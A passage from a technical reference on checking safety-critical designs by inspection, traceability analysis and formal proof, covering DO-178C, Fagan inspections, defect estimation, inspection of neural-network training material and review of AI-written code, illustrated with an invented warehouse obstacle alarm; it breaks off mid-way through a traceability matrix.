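# Checking the design of AI systems by inspection, traceability analysis and formal proof

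## Design levels and the checks made between them

Engineers describe a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can injure or kill people, at several levels of detail before they build it. They write down what the whole system must do, then what its software must do, then how the software divides into parts, and finally the code. Each of these descriptions is a design level. When engineers finish a level, they compare it with the one above, long before they have a product to test. They have three main analytical methods for this. In an inspection, people with assigned roles read a document against set criteria. In traceability analysis, engineers follow recorded links between the levels and look for gaps. In a formal proof, they show mathematically that a design has a stated property, usually with a program that checks the steps.

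The practice of checking one design level against another began with software that people write by hand. Manufacturers now want to put trained neural networks into the same products, but these checks can only partly be applied to a network, because nobody wrote down its behaviour.

### Why engineers check a design before they can test it

Software does not wear out, so a program that fails after long use usually had the flaw from the start, because somebody made a mistake in a requirement, a design or a line of code. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a report on tools for certifying new software, describes how such a flaw can do harm. A fault, such as a missing check in the code, causes an error in how a component works. The error can lead to a failure, which is a departure from the intended behaviour, and the failure can cause a hazard, which is a potentially dangerous event.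 Design checks are meant to find the fault, which is the first step in this sequence.

Testing finds a wrong requirement late, and sometimes not at all. Testers take their expected results from the requirements, so code that correctly implements a wrong requirement passes its tests. Shankar and colleagues blame wrong or vague requirements for the failure of many software projects and treat this as common knowledge, but they give no count. Tests also cover only a sample of the possible inputs. A function with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 possible input pairs, and a machine running a million tests a second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all.

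A developer who wants approval for a product submits an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Shankar and colleagues judge such a case by how easily a sceptical reviewer can find a flaw in one of its steps without testing or analysing the whole integrated system. Design levels make this possible because the reviewer can take two neighbouring levels and check only whether the lower one meets the requirements of the upper one.

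### Down the levels and up again

The system requirements are the top level and cover the whole product, including hardware. Engineers derive the high-level requirements from them, which state what the software must do but not how. In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, who heads the certification firm Verocel, told Wong that these should express how the software is intended to behave at its boundaries to the system. The next level is the design, which consists of the architecture and the low-level requirements. The architecture divides the software into modules and defines how they interact. The low-level requirements specify what each module must do, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. The source code follows and is the last level that people read.

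In an invented example, a fixed camera watches a marked zone in a warehouse, and a siren must sound when an obstacle enters it. The software has a camera stage that takes a picture every 0.5 seconds, a neural detector that decides whether the picture shows an obstacle, and an alarm stage that drives the siren. One requirement at each level might read as follows.

- System requirement SYS-1: The system shall sound an alert within 2.0 seconds of an obstacle entering the zone.
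- High-level requirement HLR-1: The software shall switch on the alert output within 1.9 seconds of an obstacle entering the zone. (The siren itself needs up to 0.1 seconds.)
- Architecture requirement ARC-1: The camera stage shall deliver a picture showing the obstacle within 0.6 seconds of its entry; the detector shall deliver its result within 0.5 seconds of receiving the picture; the alarm stage shall switch on the alert output within 0.5 seconds of a positive result.
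- Low-level requirement LLR-1, for the alarm stage: Every 0.4 seconds, read the detection flag; if the flag is 1, set the alert output to 1.
- Source code: `if detection_flag == 1: alert_output = 1`, inside a loop that a timer starts every 0.4 seconds.

The camera stage needs 0.6 seconds because an obstacle may appear just after one picture is taken, 0.5 seconds before the next, which then takes 0.1 seconds to deliver. The three allowances total 1.6 seconds, which is 0.3 seconds below the limit in HLR-1.

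Engineers draw this sequence as the left arm of a letter V, with the code at the point. The right arm climbs back up through the tests. Unit tests exercise single pieces of code against the low-level requirements, integration tests exercise the joined pieces against the architecture and the high-level requirements, and system tests exercise the finished product against the system requirements. Each stage of testing thus sits opposite the level that supplies its expected results. The checks in this reference belong to the left arm and run between one level and the next. (For components trained on data, European aviation regulators use a W-shaped variant.)

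The V shows which document depends on which, but teams don't have to work through it in one pass. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists waterfall, agile and model-based development among the workflows that can satisfy DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. In any workflow, the developer must keep two-way links between the requirements at all levels, the code and the test data.

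Some developers have merged the high-level and low-level requirements into one document to save effort. Certification authorities objected to this in 2003. Applicants who merged the levels tended to leave out the links between them and failed to identify derived requirements, which come from a design decision and have no source in the level above. DO-178C still allows a single level for simple software, with a note that the applicant may have to justify it.

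### Verification and validation, analysis and testing

Verification checks that each level meets the requirements of the level above, while validation checks that those requirements are right. In the warehouse, verifying HLR-1 against SYS-1 means confirming that 1.9 seconds for the software plus 0.1 for the siren makes the required 2.0. Validation means checking whether 2.0 seconds is short enough. If a cart rolls at 3 metres a second, it covers 6 metres before the alert, so in a zone 4 metres deep the siren sounds after the cart has crossed it. The system would then be useless even if every level passed verification.

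A proposal called Overarching Properties, which Shankar and colleagues describe, divides the checks in a similar way. The developer must show that the stated intent of the system is accurate, that the design is correct with respect to that intent, and that anything in the system that does not trace back to the intent, such as additions the designers made on their own, is harmless. Validation checks the intent, and verification checks that the design is correct.

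*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, shows how far verification depends on validation. Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. One of its conclusions is that the high-level requirements are "a satisfactory refinement of system requirements". In discussing whether the argument is adequate, they observe that it relies fundamentally on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. An auditor who finds every check between levels in order therefore hasn't yet learned anything about SYS-1 itself.

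In testing, an engineer runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, while in analysis the engineer examines a description (a requirement, a model or the code) without running the product. Both methods can serve validation as well as verification. In *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues report three case studies on spacecraft fault protection. Engineers applied formal methods very early, to validate requirements that were still changing, and fed the results back into the projects.

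### What each technique takes in, yields and finds

Suppose the warehouse staff complain of false alarms, and a designer adds another low-level requirement, LLR-2: switch on the alert output only if two pictures in a row gave a positive result. The requirement is clear and a programmer could code it immediately, but it makes the system miss its deadline. The three techniques would reveal this problem in different ways.

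Inspectors check the document under review against the level above it and a list of criteria. They list the defects, with the place of each in the text, and decide whether the author must rework the document. Inspectors are good at finding defects that only a reader who understands the subject would notice. They would ask what counts as an obstacle in SYS-1 (a pallet, a person, a plastic bag?) and whether "entering" means crossing the line or standing wholly inside it. They may well pass LLR-2, because its wording has no fault and its effect on timing appears only when somebody adds up numbers from other pages.

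Traceability analysis uses the items at two levels and the recorded links between them to produce a list of irregularities. A high-level requirement with no link downward suggests that part of the design is missing. A low-level requirement with no link upward is either unjustified or derived. LLR-2 would be listed here, since no requirement above it mentions false alarms. DO-178C requires developers at the stricter levels to pass derived low-level requirements to the system safety assessment, where someone should check how much delay the second picture adds. The analyst also judges whether the items below a requirement are together sufficient to meet it, because a link shows only that somebody believed two items belong together.

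For a formal proof, engineers need a mathematical model of the design and a property written in the same notation. They get a proof, a counterexample or, if the problem is too hard for the tool, no answer. In this example, the property is that the alert output comes on no later than 1.9 seconds after any obstacle enters. Suppose an obstacle enters at time t. By ARC-1, the picture arrives by t + 0.6, the detector's result by t + 1.1 and the alert output by t + 1.6, so the property holds for every t. LLR-2 makes the stage wait for a second picture, 0.5 seconds later, which raises the bound to t + 2.1, and the property fails. The counterexample is an obstacle that enters just after a picture is taken, when every stage takes its maximum time. The siren can then sound as late as 2.2 seconds after entry. Hundreds of test trials might never hit that combination, but the proof attempt finds it because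 it covers every moment of entry.

The proof covers only the model. If the real camera takes 0.5 seconds to deliver a picture on a cold morning, instead of the 0.1 seconds assumed in the model, the siren may sound as late as 2.1 seconds after the entry, even though the derivation is still valid. The derivation also rests on the unproved assumption that the detector returns a positive result whenever an obstacle is in the picture.

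Proof of this kind has been used in industry for some time. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes a framework that translates design models from popular commercial modelling languages into input for model checkers and theorem provers, and includes three case studies on industrial systems. *DO-333 Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller) applies three classes of formal method to one avionics example, a dual-channel flight guidance system, to show what evidence each could supply towards the verification objectives of DO-178C. It does not attempt a complete certification.

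### How the assurance level decides the amount of checking

DO-178C goes back to a document published in 1982. RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished the present version in November 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. It lists objectives rather than prescribing methods, and the developer proposes activities to meet them. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software's assurance level, which the system safety assessment sets according to the worst harm a failure could cause. Some objectives also require independence, which means that an item's author may not be the one who checks it.

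| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Checks on high-level requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | 7 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some on board | 69 | 18 | 7 |
| C | Major: safety margin much reduced | 62 | 5 | 6 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin, inconvenience | 26 | 2 | 3 |
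| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from the objectives that Dmitriev and colleagues reproduce. At levels A and B, engineers must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, can be verified, conform to the project's standards, trace to the system requirements and contain accurate algorithms. Level C drops the check on the target computer. Level D keeps only the checks for compliance, accuracy and consistency, and traceability.

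The levels differ more sharply further down the V. Levels A to C require developers to produce low-level requirements and to check both these and the code, but level D does not. For the design, the code and the adequacy of the tests, level D requires developers to check only that the separation between software of different levels holds, that any configuration data files are correct and complete, and that tests cover the high-level requirements. If the warehouse alarm were level D airborne software, nobody would have to review LLR-2. Its effect would show up only if a test of HLR-1 happened to start at the wrong moment between two pictures.

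The next table matches the stages of design to the techniques. It also includes one related form of analysis, listed at the stage where engineers most often use it.

| Stage | Inspection | Traceability analysis | Formal proof | Related analysis | DO-178C levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Accuracy, consistency, clear wording | Links to system requirements | Requirements free of contradiction, or with a stated property | Failure analysis: what harm follows if a function or part fails | A to D, with fewer checks at C and D |
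| Architecture and low-level requirements | Compliance with high-level requirements | Links to high-level requirements; derived items singled out | Design model with the property that the level above states | Model checking: automatic search of all states of a model for a violation | A to C; at D only the separation of software |
| Source code | Compliance with low-level requirements and coding rules | Links from code to low-level requirements | Code that satisfies its contract | Static analysis: search of the code, without running it, for classes of error | A to C; at D only configuration data |

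A technique can apply to more than one row. Model checking is itself a formal method, and Shankar and colleagues apply it to high-level requirements, both for single components and for how they behave together. A contract, in the last row, is a low-level requirement in logical form. It states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what the code then guarantees. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes how programmers can write low-level requirements as contracts in the language SPARK, formally analyse the code against them and use that analysis to justify less testing. AdaCore sells the tools for this, but the approach follows DO-333, the official supplement to DO-178C on formal methods.

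Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. Part 3 covers software. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. DO-178C lists objectives and leaves the methods open, whereas IEC 61508-3 lists techniques for each stage of development and recommends the more rigorous ones more strongly at higher integrity levels. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to explain why. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft specification for AI systems, names IEC 61508, the railway standard EN 50128 and the automotive standard ISO 26262 as standards that recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. Under DO-178C, a reviewer checks whether the evidence meets the objective. Under IEC 61508-3, the reviewer also checks whether the developer chose suitable techniques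 for the integrity level.

### The draft ISO/IEC 42119-3

The draft standard ISO/IEC 42119-3 deals with the verification and validation analysis of AI systems. It covers trained components, conventional components and the interaction between them, from initial project definition to monitoring in service. Part 2 of the series, published in November 2025, covers testing (ISO/IEC, 2025).

Part 3 uses the word "analysis" in a sense that may be unfamiliar to safety engineers. ISO/IEC define it as formal methods, simulation and evaluation, where evaluation includes benchmarks, statistical measures of accuracy and methods for explaining a model's outputs. Of the three techniques described above, only formal proof falls within that definition. Simulation and benchmarks involve running a model, which many engineers would call testing. The draft is more useful on timing. Formal methods can start early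 and continue throughout, but simulation has to wait for a prototype. In the draft's four steps for formal methods, engineers specify the properties, build an abstract model of the system, use a tool to check the model against the properties, and keep monitoring the real system to see that it still complies.

Voting on the final draft of 42119-3 ran from July to September 2025, and in October the draft went back to its committee. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second final draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026. In August 2026 the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed that second draft as the most recent version. A supplier who claims conformity with 42119-3 should therefore say which draft they mean.

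### What a neural network is

The detector in the warehouse is a neural network, a program that turns one list of numbers (the brightness of each point in a picture) into another (say, a score for "obstacle present"). The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. With inputs 0.5 and 0.2, weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.3, the sum is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the neuron passes on 0.5. With inputs 0.1 and 0.6, the sum is −0.7, and the neuron passes on 0. The number of layers and neurons, the connections between them and the activation functions make up the network's architecture, which is distinct from the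 architecture of the surrounding software. Engineers choose the network's architecture. A large network may have millions of weights.

Engineers obtain the weights by training the network. They collect example pictures, label each one as showing an obstacle or not, and run a training algorithm, which repeatedly compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. They then measure the network's performance on test pictures kept out of the training. For the kind of network that Dmitriev and colleagues consider, the weights stay fixed after training, and the product only computes outputs for new inputs, a phase known as inference. Other networks go on learning in operation, which makes them much harder to assure. The inference code is short and ordinary, mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and the same code could serve a network that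 recognises cats. Whether the detector recognises a child in the zone therefore depends on the weights, and no one can point to the weight that implements HLR-1.

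## Inspecting requirements, designs and training materials

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the best-known procedure for inspecting software, which IBM had then used for about three years. Fagan defined an error as any condition that makes a program malfunction or keeps it from giving the specified result. His teams inspected designs, code, test plans and manuals, and later users extended the procedure to requirements. It also suits much of the material used to train neural networks, because people write that material and can read it, though nobody can read the resulting weights.

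### The steps of a Fagan inspection

Four people usually take part in an inspection. The moderator runs it, has special training for it and preferably comes from another project. The designer wrote the design, the coder turns it into code, and the tester writes or runs the tests. If one person did both the design and the code, that person acts as the designer, and a programmer who does similar work takes the coder's role.

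1. Entry: The author brings the document to a defined state. A design is ready when each statement corresponds to 3 to 10 code instructions, and code is ready when it first compiles without errors.
2. Overview: The designer explains the subject to the whole team. Code inspections can skip this step.
3. Preparation: Each participant studies the document alone, with a checklist and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections found most often.
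4. Meeting: A reader, usually the coder, explains the design in their own words while everyone looks for errors. The reader covers every piece of logic and follows every branch at least once, with the documents from the level above at hand. When the team recognises an error, the moderator notes its type and severity, and whether something is missing, wrong or superfluous. The team doesn't search for solutions.
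5. Rework: The moderator issues a written report within a day, and the author resolves every item in it.
6. Follow-up and exit: The moderator confirms that nothing is still open. If the author reworked more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Below 5%, the moderator may check the corrections alone.

Reading speed matters, because a team that hurries will skim. Fagan gave these starting values for systems programming.

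| Step | Design | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | 500 lines an hour | Not needed |
| Preparation | 100 lines an hour | 125 lines an hour |
| Meeting | 130 lines an hour | 150 lines an hour |
| Rework | 20 hours per 1,000 lines | 16 hours per 1,000 lines |

For 1,000 lines of design and a team of four, that makes 99 person-hours, with 8 for the overview, 40 for preparation, 31 for the meetings and 20 for rework. Fagan limited meetings to two hours, at most twice a day, because teams find fewer errors after that. He also insisted that managers never use the results to appraise programmers.

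These numbers do not apply to every site. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) advised each site to set its own exit and reinspection criteria, checklists and time estimates. An auditor should ask for the site's own values, then for records of who attended, how long they prepared, how many lines they covered per hour, and who confirmed each correction. If the records show that a two-hour meeting covered 2,000 lines, the auditor has reason to doubt the inspection, even if it found few defects.

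Many teams hold walkthroughs instead of inspections, with the author leading colleagues through the work. Fagan describes walkthroughs as having no trained moderator, fixed roles, error checklist or systematic follow-up, and says the participants discuss alternative designs as well as errors. He found inspections and walkthroughs hard to compare because walkthrough practice varies so much.

### What Fagan measured

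In Fagan's first trial, 3 programmers designed part of an operating system and 13 coded it. Coding productivity was 23% higher than without inspections, even with the inspection time included. Later tests found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in the inspected code than in a sample that had gone through walkthroughs. The design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines and the code inspection saved 51, but a third inspection, after unit testing, took 20 hours more than it saved.

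The second trial took place at the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote an application of 4,439 statements. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit tests found another 8 per thousand. No further errors appeared in acceptance testing or in six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82% of all known errors. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, compared with the 62 that Aetna's estimating program had predicted.

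Nobody assigned projects to the two methods at random, and the 82% figure excludes any error that was still hidden after six months. Fagan warned that the results might not be representative. The trials are good evidence that inspections can save at least as much effort as they take, but a project can't assume that its own inspections will catch four errors in five.

### How inspectors should read

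Even when a procedure sets out roles and meetings, inspectors still have to decide how to look for defects. According to *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999), most companies either leave this to intuition or hand out a checklist of yes/no questions. The paper identifies four weaknesses in checklists. The questions come from past defects, so inspectors overlook new kinds. There are often too many questions, with no instructions for answering them. Inspectors don't have to record how they reached an answer, so nobody can repeat the analysis. Every inspector also has to check everything, which gives them too much detail to deal with.

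In perspective-based reading, each inspector reads the document as someone who will later use it, and must produce something from it: the tester writes test cases, the developer sketches a design and the user drafts a manual. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, by Basili, Green and colleagues, lists as one of the tester's questions whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result. That question would expose the problem with LLR-2, the warehouse requirement for two positive pictures in a row, because a test of its timing would contradict the test for HLR-1.

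Basili and colleagues tested the technique on professional developers at NASA, 12 in a pilot and 14 in a second run. The developers read requirements documents in which the researchers had planted defects. On the first day they used their usual method, and two days later they learned one perspective and applied it to different documents. They worked alone, and the researchers then combined their results to simulate teams of three. The table gives the share of planted defects that these teams found. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the technique had no effect.

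| Run and type of document | Usual technique | Perspective-based | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, general | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| Pilot, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| Second run, general | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| Second run, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

Between the runs, the researchers shortened the NASA documents, which readers had found too long for one session. The main weakness of the design is that everyone used the new technique second, so practice may account for part of the gain. Individual scores were also low. In the second run, a single reader found 25% of the defects in the general documents with the usual technique and 32% with the new, perspective-based one. One reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a requirements document is sound.

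Laitenberger and colleagues compared perspectives with checklists for inspecting code, in three studies with 60 developers at Bosch Telecom. Teams of two found more defects with perspectives and spent less effort per defect. For requirements, Basili and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Porter in which readers with specific scenarios did about 35% better than others, while a checklist was no better than no guidance. Those scenarios were based on classes of defect, not on users of the document, and two later experiments with students did not confirm their advantage. On balance the evidence favours giving each reader a different task with a written result, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

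Adding inspectors helps only up to a point. Laitenberger and colleagues report an experiment on code inspections in which two inspectors did clearly better than one, but four did little better than two.

### Whether the meeting is worth its cost

Fagan expected the team to find most errors in the meeting. Researchers later measured the meeting gain, the share of an inspection's defects that nobody had noticed before the meeting. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues report two AT&T studies with different results in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. The average gain was about 5% in 20 design inspections and 33% in more than 100 code inspections, where the gain from individual meetings ranged from 0 to 80%.

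The researchers then asked developers how they worked. Some looked for defects during preparation and used the meeting to collect them, while others only familiarised themselves with the code and started searching in the meeting. A high gain may therefore mean only that people had put off searching until the meeting. Where the meeting notes were detailed enough to tell, only 30% of the gains followed a visible group discussion.

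In a controlled experiment reported in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, Johnson and Tjahjono (1998) had 24 groups of three review software with and without meetings. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort and didn't find significantly more defects. They did remove more false positives (reported defects that weren't real), and the participants preferred them. In *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, two researchers who had each run such an experiment re-analysed both sets of data and found striking similarities.

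Meetings can also lose defects, when a team drops a genuine defect that a member had reported. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* covers 31 teams that inspected a requirements document. On average, the teams lost more defects in the meeting than they gained, and they were more likely to lose a defect that few members had found. Teams should therefore spend most of their time on individual reading, have each member list defects before the meeting, and use a short meeting to sort out false positives. Afterwards, the moderator should compare the final report with the individual lists and ask why any item is missing.

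### Estimating how many defects remain

Separate lists also make it possible to estimate how many defects nobody found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose Anna finds 20 defects in a document and Ben finds 15, of which 10 are also on Anna's list. Ben found 10 of Anna's 20, or half. If he finds half of all defects, his 15 are half of the total, so the document has about 30. In general, the estimated total is

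N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two inspectors' counts and m is the number in common. Together they know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 defects, so about 5 remain. The team must remove false positives first and agree which entries describe the same defect. With numbers this small, a single match makes a difference. If Anna and Ben had 9 defects in common, the estimate would be 33 with 7 remaining, and if they had 11 it would be 27 with 3 remaining.

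The calculation assumes that the inspectors work independently, so that Ben is equally likely to find a defect whether or not Anna found it. This is rarely quite true, because some defects are easy for everyone to find. Suppose the document really has 50 defects, 8 obvious and 42 subtle. Both inspectors find all 8 obvious ones. Anna also finds 12 subtle ones and Ben finds 7, with 2 in common, as expected by chance (42 × 12/42 × 7/42 = 2). Anna has again found 20 defects and Ben 15, with 10 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 30. It implies that 5 defects remain, but there are actually 25. The estimate is also too low if the inspectors copy from each other's lists.

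Different reading tasks have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. A tester and a user who look for different things will find few of the same defects, perhaps 5 instead of 10, and the estimate rises to 60 even if the true number is much lower. The method works best when inspectors read the same material in the same way, which conflicts with the advice to give them different perspectives. A team can use a high estimate as a reason to inspect again, but a low estimate doesn't prove that a document is free of defects.

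Fagan used a simpler estimate based on past performance. If a team usually catches half of the errors in an inspection and finds 10 this time, about 10 are left. This estimate needs records from earlier projects, and it fails when the new material is unlike the old.

### What inspectors can read before training starts

For the warehouse detector, the team can inspect at least six kinds of material before anyone trains the network.

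Inspectors first check that the requirements can be tested. "Detect obstacles reliably" is too vague to test and could be replaced with "miss no more than 1 in 1,000 people who enter the zone". Inspectors then check the statement of the operational design domain (ODD), which lists the conditions under which the detector is meant to work, such as the range of light levels, the position of the camera and the kinds of object. "Normal indoor lighting" is a defect in an ODD statement, because one reader will think of a bright afternoon and another of a single emergency lamp.

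Data requirements state what the training and test pictures must contain. Inspectors compare them with the ODD, condition by condition, and ask how many pictures each condition needs. If the ODD includes people crouching, but the data requirements mention only "people", the collected pictures may not show anyone crouching.

Labelling instructions define what labellers should mark as an obstacle in the pictures. SYS-1 leaves unclear whether a pallet halfway across the line has entered the zone, so someone has to decide how to label it. The best perspective for inspecting the instructions is the labeller's. Two inspectors separately label the same 20 pictures, including awkward ones, using only the written instructions. If they disagree and the instructions don't settle the matter, they have found a defect before it affects thousands of labels.

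There are too many labels to read, so inspectors take a random sample of pictures and label them again without seeing the existing labels. If they find no errors in 300 pictures, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If they find 6, the observed rate is 2%, and the true rate is plausibly between about 0.7% and 4.3%. A random sample contains too few rare cases to check their labels reliably. If children appear in one picture in 200, a sample of 300 will contain one or two such pictures on average, so the team needs an additional sample for each rare condition that matters to safety.

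Training scripts are ordinary code, and inspectors can read them at Fagan's rates, but some of the defects are specific to training. The camera takes two pictures a second, so a cart that crosses the zone in 4 seconds produces about 8 nearly identical pictures. A script that divides pictures at random will put some of these in the training set and others in the test set, which makes the test results look better than they should. Another script might mirror pictures to get more examples. If the zone is on the left of the picture, a mirrored cart appears on the right, outside the zone, but still has the label "obstacle". Settings such as the number of passes through the data are usually in a short file, which inspectors check for values that nobody can justify.

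The checklist below is meant to avoid the weaknesses that Laitenberger and colleagues describe. Each row gives the inspector a task with a written result, and a team can divide the rows among its members. The experiments on reading techniques used requirements and code, so it is unclear how well their findings apply to labelling instructions.

| Material | Task for the inspector, with a written result | What counts as a defect |
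|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the detector | Write one test with a pass limit for each requirement | No measurable limit; two tests that contradict each other |
| ODD statement | List every condition with its range, and describe three situations just outside | A condition without a range; no stated response outside the ODD |
| Data requirements | For each ODD condition, note the number of training and test pictures required | A condition without a number; no rule about where pictures come from |
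| Labelling instructions | Label 20 pictures alone, then compare with a second inspector | A disagreement that the text doesn't settle |
| Sample of labels | Relabel 300 random pictures, plus a sample of each rare condition, without seeing the old labels | An error rate above the agreed limit; errors that cluster in one kind of picture |
| Training scripts | Follow one picture by hand from the file to the network's input, and do the same in the product's code | A difference between the two paths; related pictures in both training and test sets; a label that is wrong after an alteration |
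| Settings | Write down the reason for each value and who chose it | No reason; a value that someone chose by looking at test results; no record of software versions or random seed |

The team should agree on a limit for label errors before it draws the sample. If a labelling instruction changes, the team should also inspect the affected labels again, much as Fagan's 5% rule requires for reworked code.

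### Wrong labels in well-known datasets

Even widely used datasets contain wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across the ten, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

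To find the errors, they first used a trained model to predict labels for examples it had not seen in training. An algorithm flagged the examples for which the model predicted, with high confidence, a label other than the recorded one. Human checkers then reviewed the flagged examples and confirmed 51% of them as errors. The estimates are lower bounds because they exclude any errors the algorithm missed.

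Error rates like these limit what a test can show. For example, a test set with 3 wrong labels in 100 can't establish whether a detector meets a requirement to miss no more than 1 obstacle in 100. A developer can use the same two-stage search to clean a dataset, and people then need to look at only a small part of it. But the search is poor at finding mistakes that labellers make consistently. If they all label a plastic bag as an empty zone, the network learns to do the same, so its output matches the labels and the search doesn't flag them. Only someone who compares the labelling instructions with the requirements is likely to notice the mistake.

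### Reviewing code that AI systems write

Developers now use AI tools to write much ordinary code, including training scripts. Inspection depends on people having time to read, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on this. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, through 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the company roughly reached it ten months later.

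By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

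Judged by the reading rates in Fagan's table, this is far from an inspection. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer's output rose from 21 to 44 pull requests a month, and the median request grew from 35 to 61 lines. If every request had the median size, a colleague reading one developer's output at 125 lines an hour would have needed about 6 hours a month in early 2025 and about 22 in April 2026.

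He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. These measures are coarse, as the researchers acknowledge, and miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company sells business software, where an unnoticed defect rarely injures anyone. He and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which AI assistance left more of the maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

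The study did not measure how many defects the AI reviewers caught, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. Some evidence comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage in 20.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for two humans. A panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that humans did.

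If AI reviewers of code overlap in the same way, a second one adds less than a second person would. The overlap would also make a capture-recapture estimate of the remaining defects too low, because two AI reviewers with the same blind spots will often agree. The same concern applies when one model both writes and reviews the code, and the independence that DO-178C requires for its strictest levels is then only nominal.

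An AI reviewer is still useful as an extra reader whose findings a person checks. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, to set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. For a safety-critical product, people should still read every script that selects, alters or labels training data, since a mistake there can change the detector's behaviour without causing any visible error in the code.

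## Tracing requirements to design and code

A team that inspects a design page by page may miss a requirement that nobody has designed anything for, because the design contains no text about it. Analysts find such gaps by using trace links to compare the lists of items at neighbouring levels.

### How engineers make and keep links

A link is easiest to record when someone writes the lower item, because the author still knows what the item is for. When the designer writes LLR-1 for the warehouse alarm, they note HLR-1 as its source. The programmer then puts "LLR-1" in a comment above the function that implements it. A requirements management tool can collect these notes and record who made each link, when, and which versions of the two items it connects. Small projects often use a spreadsheet, which becomes error-prone once several people edit hundreds of requirements.

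Engineers trace links in both directions. In forward tracing, they start from a requirement and look for the lower-level items that implement it. In backward tracing, they start from a function or a low-level requirement and look for the reason it exists. The links are many-to-many because a requirement usually needs several functions, and one function may serve several requirements.

### A worked matrix

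A traceability matrix is a table that lists the items of one level down the side and the items of another across the top, with a mark wherever two items are linked. Suppose the warehouse alarm now has six high-level requirements.

- HLR-1: Switch on the alert output within 1.9 seconds of an obstacle entering the zone.
- HLR-2: Keep the alert output on until the zone has been clear for at least 3 seconds.
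- HLR-3: Switch on the fault lamp within 5 seconds of a camera failure.
- HLR-4: Record the date and time of every alert.
- HLR-5: Sound the siren while a supervisor holds down the test button.
- HLR-6: Switch on the fault lamp within 5 seconds if the light in the zone falls below 50 lux (about as dim as a poorly lit corridor).

The matrix below links the high-level requirements to nine low-level requirements, and its last column lists the twelve functions in the code. The team has withdrawn LLR-2, which violated the deadline in HLR-1, and won't reuse its number, so that old reports stay unambiguous.

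| Low-level requirement | HLR-1 | HLR-2 | HLR-3 | HLR-4 | HLR-5 | HLR-6 | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR-1: Every 0.4 seconds, read the detection flag; if it is 1, set the alert output to 1 | X | | | | | | `update_alert` |
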